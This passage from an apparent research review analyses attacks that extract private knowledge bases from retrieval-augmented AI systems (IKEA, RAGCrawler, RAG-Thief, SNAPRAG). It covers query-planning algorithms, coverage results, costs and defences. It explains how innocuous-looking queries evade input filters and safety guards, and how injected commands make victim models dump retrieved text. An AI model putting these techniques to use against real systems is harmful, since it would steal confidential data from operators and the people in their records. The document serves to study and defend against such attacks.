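According to the paper's introduction, IKEA "extracts over 91% of text chunks". The 91% is an efficiency score from one of the medical runs, not the share of stored chunks extracted. If the system passes four chunks to its language model for each query, as it did in the paper's tests of the stolen text, 256 queries can retrieve at most 1,024 chunks, less than 1% of the medical conversations.

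Part of IKEA's lead comes from leaving out the command that makes explicit queries resemble one another. In a separate test, a language model made up questions without anchors or feedback. These questions scored 45% on the medical conversations, 37% on Harry Potter and 29% on Pokémon, matching or beating all three explicit attacks on each store.

Anchors account for much of the rest. In a shorter test on the medical conversations, drawing anchors at random raised the score from 45% to 73%. Learning from failed queries raised it to 88%, moving to nearby concepts raised it to 87%, and combining the two raised it to 92%. Moving as far as possible from everything already retrieved scored 25%, because the questions often left the store's subject and the system answered only 49% of them. An explicit attack can still work after such a jump because it instructs the system to output whatever the retriever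 returned, relevant or not.

In the table, IKEA and the victims both used the open encoder MPNet, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. When the victims used BGE instead, IKEA's score rose slightly on the medical conversations, to 91%, but fell to 61% on Harry Potter and 42% on Pokémon. The system answered about as many of the Pokémon questions as before, so the drop there came from repeated retrievals. The mismatch between encoders may have caused the repetition, or BGE may return the same Pokémon more often.

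IKEA appeals to attackers mainly because its queries look harmless. Input filters that blocked every query from the three explicit attacks barely changed IKEA's scores.

### Extraction as a coverage problem

IKEA chooses each query mostly in response to the latest answer and does not track its overall coverage of the store. In *Connect the Dots*, Yao and colleagues treat extraction as an adaptive coverage problem over the whole store. Each query reveals a set of chunks, which may depend partly on chance, and the attacker uses everything revealed so far to pick the next query as the one that would add most to its coverage.

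The value of a query $q$ at any moment is its expected marginal gain, the number of new chunks it would retrieve on average. If $R$ is the set of chunks already covered, this is

$$\Delta(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\mathcal{D}_k(q) \setminus R|\,\right]$$

A greedy attacker always sends the query with the largest gain. For example, suppose a store holds five documents, and the attacker can send two queries, chosen from three questions. Each question retrieves three documents, but the system refuses the first and third questions one time in ten. A refusal counts as retrieving nothing, as in the paper's experiments.

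| Question | Documents | Chance of an answer | Gain at the start | Gain after question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 90% | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 3.0 | – |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 90% | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The greedy attacker sends question 2 and covers documents 2, 3 and 4. Questions 1 and 3 can now add only one document each, so the expected gain from either falls to 0.9, and the attacker expects to finish with 3.9 documents. A better plan starts with question 1. If the system answers, the attacker sends question 3 and expects 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 documents. If it refuses, the attacker sends question 2 and gets 3. This plan yields an average of 0.9 × 4.8 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.62 documents, the best attainable result, and the greedy attacker's 3.9 is 84% of that.

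Greedy choice can never do much worse than this, for two reasons. Another query never reduces coverage, and a query's expected gain never grows as the attacker covers more. Let $\text{OPT}$ be the expected coverage of the best possible attacker with $B$ queries. At any point, that attacker's $B$ queries would together make up the greedy attacker's shortfall. Because gains only shrink, at least one available query must make up at least $1/B$ of the shortfall on average, and the greedy choice is at least as good as that one. Each query therefore multiplies the shortfall by at most $1 - 1/B$, and after $B$ queries

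$$\text{greedy coverage} \;\ge\; \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{B}\right)^{B}\right)\text{OPT} \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)\text{OPT} \approx 0.63\,\text{OPT}$$

With two queries, the first bound is 75%. It approaches 63% as the budget grows.

The guarantee applies to an attacker who can calculate the gain of every possible question. This requires knowing which chunks each question would retrieve and which chunks earlier questions have already retrieved, and an attacker with black-box access can see neither. Yao and colleagues' program, RAGCrawler, only estimates the gain, and it considers only questions about things it has already come across. The proof does not bound the error in these estimates. It also assumes that the system handles each query independently, which an assistant that remembers the conversation may not do. The guaranteed 63% is a share of the best attainable coverage,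 not of the whole store, so RAGCrawler's average coverage of 66.8% neither confirms nor contradicts the guarantee.

The proof in *Silent Leaks* also covers an idealised attack rather than the implemented one. It shows that an idealised IKEA needs at most a constant multiple of the minimum number of queries. But this version leaves a cluster once too few of the retrieved documents are new, which a real attacker can't check because they never see those documents.

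### Estimating the gain from a graph

RAGCrawler uses a knowledge graph in place of the missing information. The nodes are entities, such as a disease or a software fault, and the edges are relations between them, such as "treated by". The attacker's language model first proposes the kinds of entity and relation to expect for the store's topic. It then extracts facts from each answer and rereads the answer for any it missed. A text encoder merges entities and relations that mean nearly the same thing, so that a reworded fact isn't counted as new. If an answer adds many new entities and relation types, the query behind it probably retrieved new chunks.

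To choose the next anchor, the program scores every entity in the graph. One part of the score is the entity's record:

$$\text{payoff}(e) = \bar{g}_e + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_e + 1}}$$

Here $\bar{g}_e$ is the average growth of the graph when $e$ was the anchor, $n_e$ is the number of times $e$ has been the anchor, and $N$ is the number of anchors chosen so far. The second term is a bonus for entities the attacker has rarely tried. After 100 choices, an untried entity gets a bonus of $2.15c$, while one that has been the anchor nine times gets $0.68c$.

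The other part looks for gaps in the graph. It favours entities that have few connections or lack a relation that others of their kind have. Yao and colleagues give the example of a software vendor's support records, where the graph contains three faults but fixes for only two. The missing relation gets a deficit of 2/3, the average number of fixes per fault. If this is among the largest deficits in the graph, the language model writes a question about how to fix the third fault. Otherwise, it writes a more general question about the chosen entity. The program discards questions too similar to earlier ones and lowers the scores of anchors that lead to refusals or empty answers.

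### Coverage in 1,000 queries

Yao and colleagues attacked four stores of 1,000 documents each, combined with four victim language models, for 16 configurations in all. Each query retrieved ten documents through a BGE encoder. After 1,000 queries, RAGCrawler had covered 66.8% of the store on average, IKEA 46.1% and RAG-Thief 9.6%. Averaging over the four victim models gives these figures for each store, in per cent:

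| Knowledge base | RAG-Thief | IKEA | RAGCrawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 papers (TREC-COVID) | 10.2 | 18.2 | 49.4 |
| Scientific papers (SciDocs) | 5.3 | 50.0 | 65.1 |
| Consumer health (NFCorpus) | 8.6 | 52.0 | 77.1 |
| Medical conversations | 14.6 | 64.0 | 75.7 |

RAGCrawler came first in all 16 configurations. RAG-Thief's average includes four zeros, because it extracted nothing from any system that ran GPT-4o-mini. Without those four, its average is 12.9%.

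The query budget was large for stores of this size. A thousand queries make 10,000 retrievals, or ten for every document, and drawing ten documents at random per query would pass 66.8% coverage after about 110 queries. RAGCrawler's best run covered 84.4% of a store, or 844 documents in 10,000 retrievals, which would score 8.4% on IKEA's efficiency measure. IKEA's scores of 58% to 87% come from shorter runs, mostly against much larger stores, where repeats are less likely. The two papers' headline percentages can therefore hardly be compared.

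Longer runs show where the graph helps. The researchers let the attacks continue for up to 5,000 queries against systems running Llama 3.1:

| Knowledge base | Queries to reach 50%: IKEA | Queries to reach 50%: RAGCrawler | Coverage after 5,000: IKEA | Coverage after 5,000: RAGCrawler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 papers | not reached | 1,107 | 19.6% | 72.5% |
| Scientific papers | 493 | 457 | 56.0% | 93.6% |
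| Consumer health | 938 | 200 | 64.0% | 97.7% |
| Medical conversations | 212 | 209 | 82.5% | 94.1% |

A record of what is missing matters most once the easy chunks have been extracted. On two of the stores, IKEA reached 50% coverage almost as quickly as RAGCrawler, but then slowed sharply. On the scientific papers, its coverage was 51.3% after 1,000 queries, and another 4,000 added less than five percentage points.

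That explanation fits the curves, but Yao and colleagues did not test it directly. They argue that without its graph or its scoring, RAGCrawler would behave like IKEA, but they report no run with either removed. The comparison with IKEA is only an indirect test, because the two programs differ in other ways as well.

The COVID-19 papers were the hardest store for both attacks to extract, presumably because documents on a single disease have similar embeddings. Switching the victim's encoder from BGE to GTE raised RAGCrawler's coverage of these papers from 49.4% to 76.5% and IKEA's from 16.1% to 39.1%, but lowered RAGCrawler's coverage of the two health stores by six to eight percentage points. RAGCrawler also covered far more of the COVID-19 papers when each query retrieved more documents, rising from about 28% with five documents per query to more than 60% with twenty.

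### Building a substitute service

Coverage measures what an attack reached, but a more practical test is whether the stolen answers can be used to run a rival service. Yao and colleagues built a substitute RAG system from each attack's answers and asked it 1,860 to 2,181 questions about each of three stores. They recorded how often it gave any answer and how similar its answers were to the victim's.

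| Knowledge base | Questions answered: RAG-Thief | Questions answered: IKEA | Questions answered: RAGCrawler | Similarity to victim: RAGCrawler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 papers | 11.3% | 22.5% | 38.4% | 0.61 |
| Scientific papers | 4.9% | 1.8% | 38.1% | 0.59 |
| Consumer health | 4.5% | 42.2% | 52.6% | 0.70 |

RAGCrawler's substitutes were the best of the three, but they left about half or more of the questions unanswered, which a customer would notice. Their answers also had little word overlap with the victim's, with ROUGE-L scores between 0.23 and 0.24.

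IKEA's result on the scientific papers is strange because the attack covered 51.3% of that store, but its substitute answered only 1.8% of the questions. RAG-Thief covered only 5.3% of the same store, and its substitute answered more. IKEA's questions may have retrieved many papers whose content never reached the answers, as happened to chunk B in the shop's handbook. This is a likelier explanation than the one Yao and colleagues give, that the theft was concentrated in a limited region, because the attack covered about half the store.

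Wang and colleagues also built substitutes from the answers IKEA collected, and describe their performance as close to the original's. This is true for one of their two tests, in which the medical substitute had to name an illness from its symptoms. It gave exactly the right name in 38% of cases, compared with 41% for the original system. Substitutes built from the other attacks, which the defences had largely blocked, scored 5% to 17%. The other test used multiple-choice questions about Pokémon, and the substitute got at most 43% right after 512 queries to a store of 1,000 entries. The original system got 94% in a different Pokémon test in the paper. Common symptoms come up in many medical conversations, so a small part of the store may be enough for the first test. A fact about one Pokémon is probably in a single entry, so the attacker needs to have extracted that entry.

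### What counts as stolen

Coşğun and colleagues ran RAGCrawler against the five systems they had used for SNAPRAG, with 1,000 queries each. RAGCrawler covered between 38.4% and 84.1% of each store, but its extraction rate never exceeded 1.0%. SNAPRAG's coverage and extraction rate differed by at most about one percentage point on every system. On the scientific papers, for instance, RAGCrawler covered 84.1% of the store and extracted 0.5%, while SNAPRAG covered 97.3% and extracted 96.9%.

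RAGCrawler extracted less than its coverage figure suggests and more than its extraction rate suggests, though both figures are correct. Coşğun and colleagues warn against reading the low extraction rates as a failure to explore the store.

Comparing meanings instead of words is less informative than it seems. Yao and colleagues embed every document in the store, find the stolen answer most similar to each one, and average the similarities. On the COVID-19 papers with Llama 3.1 as the victim, RAGCrawler scored 0.59 and IKEA 0.50, although RAGCrawler had covered three times as much. Any passage about COVID-19 somewhat resembles any paper about COVID-19, including papers the attack never reached.

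A language model can also produce such passages from memory. To measure this, Wang and colleagues put the same 256 questions to Llama 3.1 with and without its document store. On medicine, the answers' average similarity to the retrieved documents was 0.71 with the store and 0.58 without it, so most of the similarity would have appeared even if the attacker had extracted nothing. ROUGE-L separated the two cases better, scoring 0.28 with the store and 0.11 without it.

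The result is clearer for questions that a model cannot answer from memory. DeepSeek-V3 got 17% of the multiple-choice questions on Pokémon right without reference text, and 92% when it could consult IKEA's stolen answers. The answers therefore contained the facts, even though their average overlap with the original entries was far below the usual threshold for an extracted chunk. Similarly, RAGCrawler's substitutes answered 38% to 53% of the questions about the original stores, of which the attack had covered 49% to 80%. The usable share of the content seems to be somewhat below coverage and far above the extraction rate.

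The measure that matters most to an owner depends on what the store contains. A publisher that licenses its texts loses most when an attacker can reproduce them word for word. For a hospital, or a vendor with internal repair notes, a paraphrase can do as much harm as an exact copy.

### The same attack in two papers

The same attack can reach very different coverage in two studies with similar setups. Coşğun and colleagues modelled two of their victims on those of Yao and colleagues, with 1,000 documents from the same collections, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a BGE encoder and ten documents per query. Both studies allowed 1,000 queries, but RAG-Thief covered 13.1% of the COVID-19 papers in one study and 86.2% in the other.

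| Attack and knowledge base | Yao and colleagues, main attacker model | Yao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Coşğun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Thief, COVID-19 papers | 13.1% | 27.1% | 86.2% |
| RAGCrawler, COVID-19 papers | 49.4% | 54.2% | 73.4% |
| RAG-Thief, scientific papers | 5.3% | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| RAGCrawler, scientific papers | 66.1% | 67.5% | 84.1% |

The two papers also disagree on how the methods rank. In the first paper, RAGCrawler is far ahead of RAG-Thief on both stores, but in the second paper, RAG-Thief does better on the COVID-19 papers.

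Some of the gap must come from the victims, and the second pair was apparently easier to explore. Coşğun and colleagues ran RAGCrawler's official code with Qwen2.5 7B as the attacker's model, as in the middle column, and still got 17 to 19 points more. Each team drew its own sample of 1,000 documents, and the encoders may be different versions of BGE.

RAG-Thief's coverage was 59 to 69 points higher than in the middle column, so the increase needs a further explanation. The attacker's model may have contributed, since in the first paper, switching to Qwen2.5 doubled RAG-Thief's coverage of the COVID-19 papers. The code may also have differed. Coşğun and colleagues used the version of RAG-Thief that Di Maio and colleagues had published, whereas Yao and colleagues mention only that they kept the original paper's default settings.

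The most likely cause is that the victims responded differently to the injected command. Yao and colleagues told their victim to answer questions from the retrieved text or say that it did not know, and they counted a refusal as retrieving nothing. When they first had a language model rewrite each query, which removes the command, RAG-Thief's coverage rose from 13.1% to 38.1% on the COVID-19 papers and from 5.3% to 56.1% on the scientific papers. The command had evidently reduced coverage, either by causing refusals or by steering every query towards the same documents. In the tests by Coşğun and colleagues, RAG-Thief extracted 84.0% of the COVID-19 papers nearly word for word, so that victim must have followed the command much of the time. They do not give the wording of their victim's instructions, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

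IKEA's results are also sensitive to the starting topic. Yao and colleagues made the attacker guess the store's topic from one opening question. The guess for the COVID-19 papers was poor ("Medical Research on Impact Factors"), yet IKEA's coverage rose from 16.1% to 39.1%, perhaps because "COVID-19" was too narrow a starting point and led to anchors that all retrieved the same papers. On the scientific papers, another poor guess cut IKEA's coverage from 51.3% to 10.8%. RAGCrawler's coverage changed by no more than seven percentage points on any store, probably because its graph soon extends beyond the initial topic.

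## What open models save the attacker, and whether they are needed

Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model without paying a fee per query. How much cheaper this makes extraction depends on how much of the attacker's spending goes on writing queries. The attacker pays for the victim system's answers, their own language model, and the computing time for whatever they run locally.

### The bill for half a knowledge base

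Coşğun and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They counted the input and output tokens of the victim's and the attacker's models until an attack had extracted half of a 1,000-chunk store, and multiplied the counts by list prices from 12 October 2026.

Take the anchor attack that Di Maio and colleagues designed, aimed at the store of Wikipedia text. The victim's model read 1.049 million tokens and wrote 0.888 million. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $10 per million output tokens, which it writes. At those rates, the victim's fees in dollars are

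$$1.049 \times 2 + 0.888 \times 10 = 10.98$$

The attacker's model, which writes the queries and picks anchors out of the stolen chunks, read 4.788 million tokens and wrote 6.248 million. At the same rates, it would cost

$$4.788 \times 2 + 6.248 \times 10 = 72.06$$

Writing the queries would cost more than six times as much as getting them answered, but the attacker can choose a cheaper model to write them. GPT-6 Luna, also from OpenAI, costs a twentieth as much as GPT-6 Sol, and a small open model rented from a hosting company costs even less. The table compares three attacks on the same store.

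| | RAG-Thief | Anchor attack | SNAPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the victim | 1,144 | 1,610 | 953 |
| Victim's fees at GPT-6 Sol's rates | $12.73 | $10.98 | $11.56 |
| Query writing at GPT-6 Sol's rates | $34.43 | $72.06 | none |
| Query writing at GPT-6 Luna's rates | $1.72 | $3.60 | none |
| Query writing at the rates for a hosted Llama 3 8B | $0.55 | $1.55 | none |
| Running time | 11.3 hours | 10.9 hours | 25.0 hours |

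An attacker who runs the language model locally pays no fee for query writing at all.

These figures apply different prices to the same token counts. Nobody ran the attacks on the listed models, which might generate many more or far fewer tokens. The difference could be large for the anchor attack. The attacker's model generated nearly 3,900 tokens for every query sent, but most of the attack's queries in the original tests were only 50 to 100 words long, including the injected command, so most of the output never reached the victim. Some of that output must have been lists of anchors, and a model that followed its instructions more closely might need far fewer tokens.

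The fees the victim charges are also uncertain, because an operator might not charge by the token. The $10.98 for 1,610 queries is about 0.7 cents per query. Yao and colleagues quote $20 per 1,000 requests for Google's Vertex AI Search, and at that rate the same queries would cost $32. A support chatbot on a public website may cost the attacker nothing to query.

Query writing adds little to the cost of RAGCrawler, the attack that plans its questions with a knowledge graph. Yao and colleagues put the cost of the attacker's model at $0.33 to $0.53 per store, compared with $20 for 1,000 requests to the victim. The attack used between 7 and 11 million tokens on each store, roughly nine tenths of them to extract facts from the answers. The cost was still low because the researchers used Doubao 1.5 lite, a lightweight closed model from ByteDance, at $0.042 per million input tokens and $0.084 per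 million output tokens. At GPT-6 Sol's rates, the same tokens would cost $20 to $34, at least as much as the victim's fees.

The victim's fees also grow quickly as an attack covers more of a store. Depending on the store, RAGCrawler needed between 568 and 4,040 queries to reach 70% coverage, which would cost $11 to $81 at the price Yao and colleagues quote.

Many real stores are far larger than 1,000 chunks. In the Wikipedia example, the anchor attack paid about 2 cents in victim's fees for each chunk it extracted. If that rate held, extracting half of a 100,000-chunk store would cost about $1,100 in victim's fees and $360 for query writing with GPT-6 Luna. It would take 161,000 queries and about 45 days. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that the number of queries and the time they take would become a problem for the attacker well before the cost of writing them.

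### Computing time

A local model has no usage fee, but running it takes machine time. The anchor attack's 1,610 queries took an average of 24.43 seconds each, including the wait for the victim's answers, or about 11 hours in total. Coşğun and colleagues used two GPUs, but one ran the victim system, which a real attacker would not have to provide. They did not give a cost for the other GPU.

Tamber and colleagues rented a GPU for about 74 cents an hour in their work on copying commercial text encoders. As a rough estimate, 11 hours at that rate would cost about $8, more than twice what it would cost to write the queries with GPT-6 Luna. The attacker would still need to run a text encoder, but an ordinary computer can do that. So an open model saves money for an attacker who already owns a good enough machine, but one who has to rent a GPU might spend less with a cheap closed model.

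SNAPRAG avoids language-model fees by searching for words with a text encoder, but the search is slow. Extracting half the store took 25 hours on the Wikipedia text and between 22 and 27 hours on each of the five stores. SNAPRAG spent much of this time preparing queries it never sent. On the Wikipedia text, it prepared 3,827 queries and sent 953. In tests on the mixed-subject store, the time per query ranged from 9 to 69 seconds depending on how thorough the search was, but thoroughness had little effect on how much the attack extracted.

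Coşğun and colleagues call SNAPRAG cost-efficient. Its total fees are the lowest on every store if the rival attacks' own language model is billed at the victim's rates. If that model is free, SNAPRAG is slightly more expensive than one rival on the Wikipedia text and the COVID-19 papers. On the Wikipedia text, it sent 41% fewer queries than the anchor attack, but the victim's answers were longer. If the attacker rented a GPU at 74 cents an hour, SNAPRAG would be clearly more expensive than its cheapest rival on three stores and about as expensive on the other two.

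Earlier word searches were much slower than that. At the speeds Di Maio and colleagues measured, preparing 300 queries would take about an hour with the anchor attack, up to 100 minutes with RAG-Thief and more than three days with the greedy embedding attack when it used the victim's own encoder. A small open language model saved the attacker a great deal of time compared with that greedy attack. Qi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their benchmark. Attacks that call a language model spend most of their time waiting for its output, while word searches use no language-model tokens but take time to try out replacements.

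### Whether the attacker needs a language model

The argument that open models make extraction cheap holds only if the attacker needs a language model to write queries and a small one that is free to download is good enough. It also requires that a closed model be a poor substitute because it would cost more, refuse some of the work or leave records with its provider.

For explicit extraction, the attacker doesn't need a language model, since SNAPRAG works without one and extracted at least as much as the attacks that use one. SNAPRAG does need the weights of an open text encoder, so it would not work if open encoders were unavailable. The much slower greedy embedding attack could use vectors from a commercial API instead. A language model still helps somewhat when the attacker guesses the victim's encoder wrong, because natural sentences transfer between encoders better than the results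 of a word search.

Implicit extraction depends much more on a language model, because questions from a fixed template often go unanswered. But the attacker does not need their own model to write the questions. In the 2024 attack on two GPTs, each GPT wrote the questions about its own files. MapSteal gets its next topics from the victim model's suggestions.

An attacker copying a language model, by contrast, can download questions instead of generating them, but still needs an open model as the starting point for the copy.

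### How strong the model has to be

Yao and colleagues ran three attacks with two attacker models, the closed Doubao 1.5 lite and the open Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The victim was always a system running Llama 3.1 with a BGE encoder. The table shows percentage coverage after 1,000 queries, averaged over four stores.

| Attack | Closed model (Doubao 1.5 lite) | Open model (Qwen2.5 7B) |
|---|---|---|
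| RAG-Thief | 15.2 | 27.5 |
| IKEA | 46.6 | 48.0 |
| RAGCrawler | 69.0 | 71.3 |

All three attacks did at least as well with the open model. The gains for IKEA and RAGCrawler are too small to mean much. RAGCrawler's coverage rose on three stores and fell slightly on the fourth, and the text it collected was a little less similar to the stored documents. RAG-Thief's coverage nearly doubled. Yao and colleagues suggest that a smaller model strays from the subject less when it continues a stolen passage, which is plausible but untested.

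The researchers conclude that RAGCrawler's success comes from its planning and hardly depends on the attacker's model. The program decides which entity to ask about and which fact is missing, leaving the language model small, well-defined tasks. This fits the results for CopyBreakRAG, where the size of the attacker's model made little difference, and for IKEA, which did nearly as well with a small open model as with GPT-4o.

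There must be a lower limit on model size, though 1 billion parameters were enough for the anchor attack. The model in RAGCrawler has a harder task, because it has to turn each answer into entries for the knowledge graph. A model with 7 billion parameters could do this, but one with 1 billion might not be able to.

The comparisons are weaker evidence about stronger models, since Doubao 1.5 lite is a budget model and GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026. A much stronger model might plan better than RAGCrawler's fixed rules and get more out of each query, but the savings would rarely cover its price. In the Wikipedia example, an attacker who spent $72 on GPT-6 Sol to write better queries could save at most $11 in the victim's fees. A stronger model would make sense only if the attacker had another reason to keep the number of queries low, such as a limit on the account.

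### What a closed model would change

The price difference between open and closed models is small, and the open one isn't always cheaper. Writing the queries for the anchor attack on the Wikipedia text costs $1.55 with Llama 3 8B and $11.48 with Llama 3.3 70B, both hosted open models, and $3.60 with GPT-6 Luna, which is closed. The cost depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens. Without open language models, an attacker who had been running one on a home computer would pay a few dollars more to extract half of this store.

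Closed models' refusals don't seem to be much of an obstacle either. Yao and colleagues ran RAGCrawler on a closed model from start to finish, and Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write IKEA's questions. Newer closed models may be stricter, but most of the work gives them little reason to refuse. The attacker's model names the diseases in a passage, lists related topics or writes a question about a treatment, and ordinary customers ask for the same things. In the anchor attack, the attacker adds the injected command afterwards, so the model doesn't have to write it. When Yao and colleagues had a language model check RAGCrawler's finished questions for suspicious intent, it flagged 1.07% of them.

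However, the provider of a closed model would see the attacker's instructions and the text the model processes, including the stolen material, as well as those questions. In the Wikipedia example, the anchor attack sent the attacker's model 5,813 prompts containing 4.8 million tokens. A provider reviewing the whole account might notice thousands of similar prompts applied to passages from what is obviously one private collection. It could then close the account, and its records would help the victim prove what had been taken.

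This is the best reason to think that open models help the attacker, but it is an inference, because the experiments did not measure how often a provider would refuse or notice such work. The advantage also depends on where the model runs. An attacker who rents an open model from a hosting company has an account there too, and possibly leaves a record. Only running the model on the attacker's own machine avoids this, and even then the victim can log every query it receives.

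### What restricting open models would achieve

The usual test for whether to restrict open models is marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines this as how much releasing a model's weights would raise or lower a risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies, and describes a high-level consensus in favour of this approach. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds very little risk if it offers only what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but most evaluations do not systematically compare models with these alternatives.

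OpenAI made such a comparison before it released its open gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares them with open and closed models that were already available. It gives the change in harmful capability more weight than in earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), citing a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, says it is unclear how much risk open models in general add compared with closed ones.

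For knowledge-base extraction, the available comparisons point to a low marginal risk. The experiment with Doubao and Qwen amounts to a direct test, and the open model added about two percentage points to RAGCrawler's coverage. A new open language model adds even less, because attackers already have the older ones. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 date from 2024, and as the *International AI Safety Report* notes in its general discussion, nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once people have downloaded it. (A ban on future releases would therefore leave today's attacks as they are.)

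Even if a ban could also remove the existing copies, attackers who wanted near-exact copies of the chunks could turn to SNAPRAG, and those who preferred ordinary questions could pay for a cheap closed model. The victim would benefit mainly because the closed provider would have records and could cut the attacker off. The size of that benefit depends on how closely providers watch for extraction. If they became good at recognising it, attackers would have a stronger reason to use open models, and the marginal risk of those models would rise.

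Removing open encoders too would have a larger effect. It would stop SNAPRAG and leave anyone trying to copy a commercial encoder without starting weights. It would do less to stop attackers from keeping track of stolen text, because they could buy embeddings from a vendor. In the Wikipedia example, the anchor attack could retrieve about 8,000 chunks, including repeats, and embedding them all would cost around 8 cents at the price Tamber and colleagues paid in 2024. Legitimate operators would also lose the encoders their own systems depend on. All the victims in the tests by Di Maio and colleagues and by Coşğun and colleagues used open encoders, and there is no reason to think that only researchers choose them.

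Without open models, researchers would lose much of their ability to study these attacks. Only the owner of a victim system can measure coverage, so they would need cooperation from companies that the results might embarrass. Coşğun and colleagues avoided this by building their victims on their own machines from open models and public datasets, which also put no real private data at risk.

Operators also use open models for defence. One proposed defence has a language model rewrite the entire knowledge base before anyone can query it. Qi and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $217 for 112,000 medical conversations and $6,097 for 517,000 emails, and take more than ten days in either case. With a closed model, the operator would also have to send every private record to another company. A hospital that wants to keep its consultations secret therefore has good reason to do the rewriting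 on its own computers, which requires an open model.

Later changes to a model provide a more serious case for restrictions. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm a model could cause later, since users can fine-tune it and weaken its safeguards. An attacker could train a small open model to write questions that draw more text out of each answer, without any provider knowing. The published attacks work well with unmodified models, so it's unclear how much such training would add.

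A new open model could matter most for copying language models, because the MapSteal experiments showed that a stronger starting model can improve a copy more than training on the victim's answers does. Restricting strong open models would therefore make copies worse. It would also deny those models' abilities to everyone who uses them without copying anything, and protect owners of closed models from lawful competition as well as theft.

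## Defences for retrieval-augmented systems

Restricting open models would do little to protect a knowledge base, so most of the protection has to come from the system's operator. The operator can limit which documents a user may reach, screen incoming queries, change what the retriever returns, control the answer, or monitor an account over many queries. The operator also knows more than the attacker, because the operator can see the retrieved chunks and their similarity scores.

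Explicit extraction is much easier to defend against than implicit extraction, because the operator can look for the injected command and the copied text. Qi and colleagues showed this difference in a 2026 benchmark of six attacks on four knowledge bases, which held medical conversations, emails, Harry Potter text and descriptions of Pokémon. Five of the attacks used the same injected command, and the sixth, IKEA, asked ordinary questions.

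The researchers tested four defences: a language model that rejects suspicious queries, a minimum similarity for retrieved chunks, an instruction not to reveal private text, and an instruction to summarise the chunks instead of repeating them. None stopped every attack, and IKEA largely evaded the query filter and the instruction not to reveal private text.

### Limiting what a user can reach

Access control determines which chunks the retriever may search for each user. If the shop makes chunk D, about the gate code, available only to its staff, no query from a customer's account can retrieve it. An account that can reach 200 of 1,000 chunks can never cover more than 20% of the store. This limit applies to both injected commands and ordinary questions, because the system doesn't have to judge the query.

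The system has to check which passages a user is allowed to see before it retrieves any. If the operator only instructs the language model to withhold certain passages from certain users, those passages are already in the prompt, and an injected command may make the model reveal them.

Access control requires the operator to label every document and keep the labels current, and a wrong label leaves an honest user without an answer. It also helps little when every customer has paid to ask about the whole store, as in Yao and colleagues' example of a support assistant. The main extraction experiments all gave the attacker access to the whole store, so they did not measure how much dividing it would help.

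Some material may be too sensitive to entrust to these defences. In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) advise operators to keep trade-secret algorithms and similar assets out of RAG systems altogether. They consider some disclosure unavoidable because a system has to use its documents to answer questions.

An operator can also change the stored documents. In SAGE, a language model rewrites every document in advance and the system retrieves only the rewritten versions, so no query can extract the original wording. Qi and colleagues tested SAGE on the Harry Potter and Pokémon stores, where it lowered the average similarity in meaning between answers and retrieved text to 53.1 out of 100, further than the secrecy or summary instruction did. VAGUE-GATE, which rewords only the sensitive details of retrieved passages, lowered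 similarity less because it left the surrounding text unchanged.

Rewriting the 1,300 Pokémon entries would cost $1.60 and take about two hours, but rewriting a large collection of emails would cost thousands of dollars. SAGE suits a publisher better than a software vendor with valuable repair notes, because the vendor's rewritten notes must keep their facts for honest customers.

### Screening the query

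The most direct filter is a language model that checks whether each query is an extraction attempt. In the benchmark, such a filter blocked most queries from the five attacks that used a command but had little effect on IKEA. A similar check by Yao and colleagues flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's questions. A better classifier might not help much, because a question about how to fix a software fault reads the same whether a customer or an attacker sends it.

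The safety training built into a commercial model also stops one attack but not another. On the systems that ran GPT-4o-mini, RAG-Thief extracted nothing, but RAGCrawler covered between 46.5% and 79.9% of each store.

Many operators already use a general safety filter, and Coşğun and colleagues tested whether one would stop SNAPRAG, their word-search attack. Their filter, Llama Guard 3, is an open model with 8 billion parameters. It checked the full prompt, including the retrieved chunks, and then the answer. A blocked query returned nothing but still counted towards the attacker's budget.

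| Knowledge base | Queries blocked (%) | Extraction rate without guard (%) | Extraction rate with guard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical text | 16.7 | 69.7 | 58.0 |
| Wikipedia text | 40.8 | 68.5 | 50.7 |
| Mixed subjects | 10.8 | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| COVID-19 papers | 6.7 | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| Scientific documents | 1.2 | 96.9 | 96.3 |

Even on the Wikipedia text, where the guard blocked two queries in five, SNAPRAG's extraction rate fell by only about a quarter. Many of its queries return chunks it already has, so the attacker misses little new text when some are blocked. RAG-Thief's rate on the same store fell only from 56.2% to 55.9%.

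Llama Guard 3 sorts text into 14 categories of hazard, none of which is extraction, and its decisions depended mostly on the subject of the store. Specialised advice accounted for 80% of the unsafe classifications on the biomedical text and 91% on the COVID-19 papers. On the Wikipedia text, half were for hate, probably because the passages cover historical conflicts and protected groups. Intellectual property and privacy, the two categories closest to extraction, made up only 19% of the unsafe classifications across the five systems. The share of blocked queries ranged from 1.2% to 40.8%, and the injected command cannot be the reason because it was the same every time.

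If the guard blocks queries because of the passages they retrieve, it may also block a customer whose ordinary question retrieves the same passages. Coşğun and colleagues sent only attack queries, so how often this would happen is unknown.

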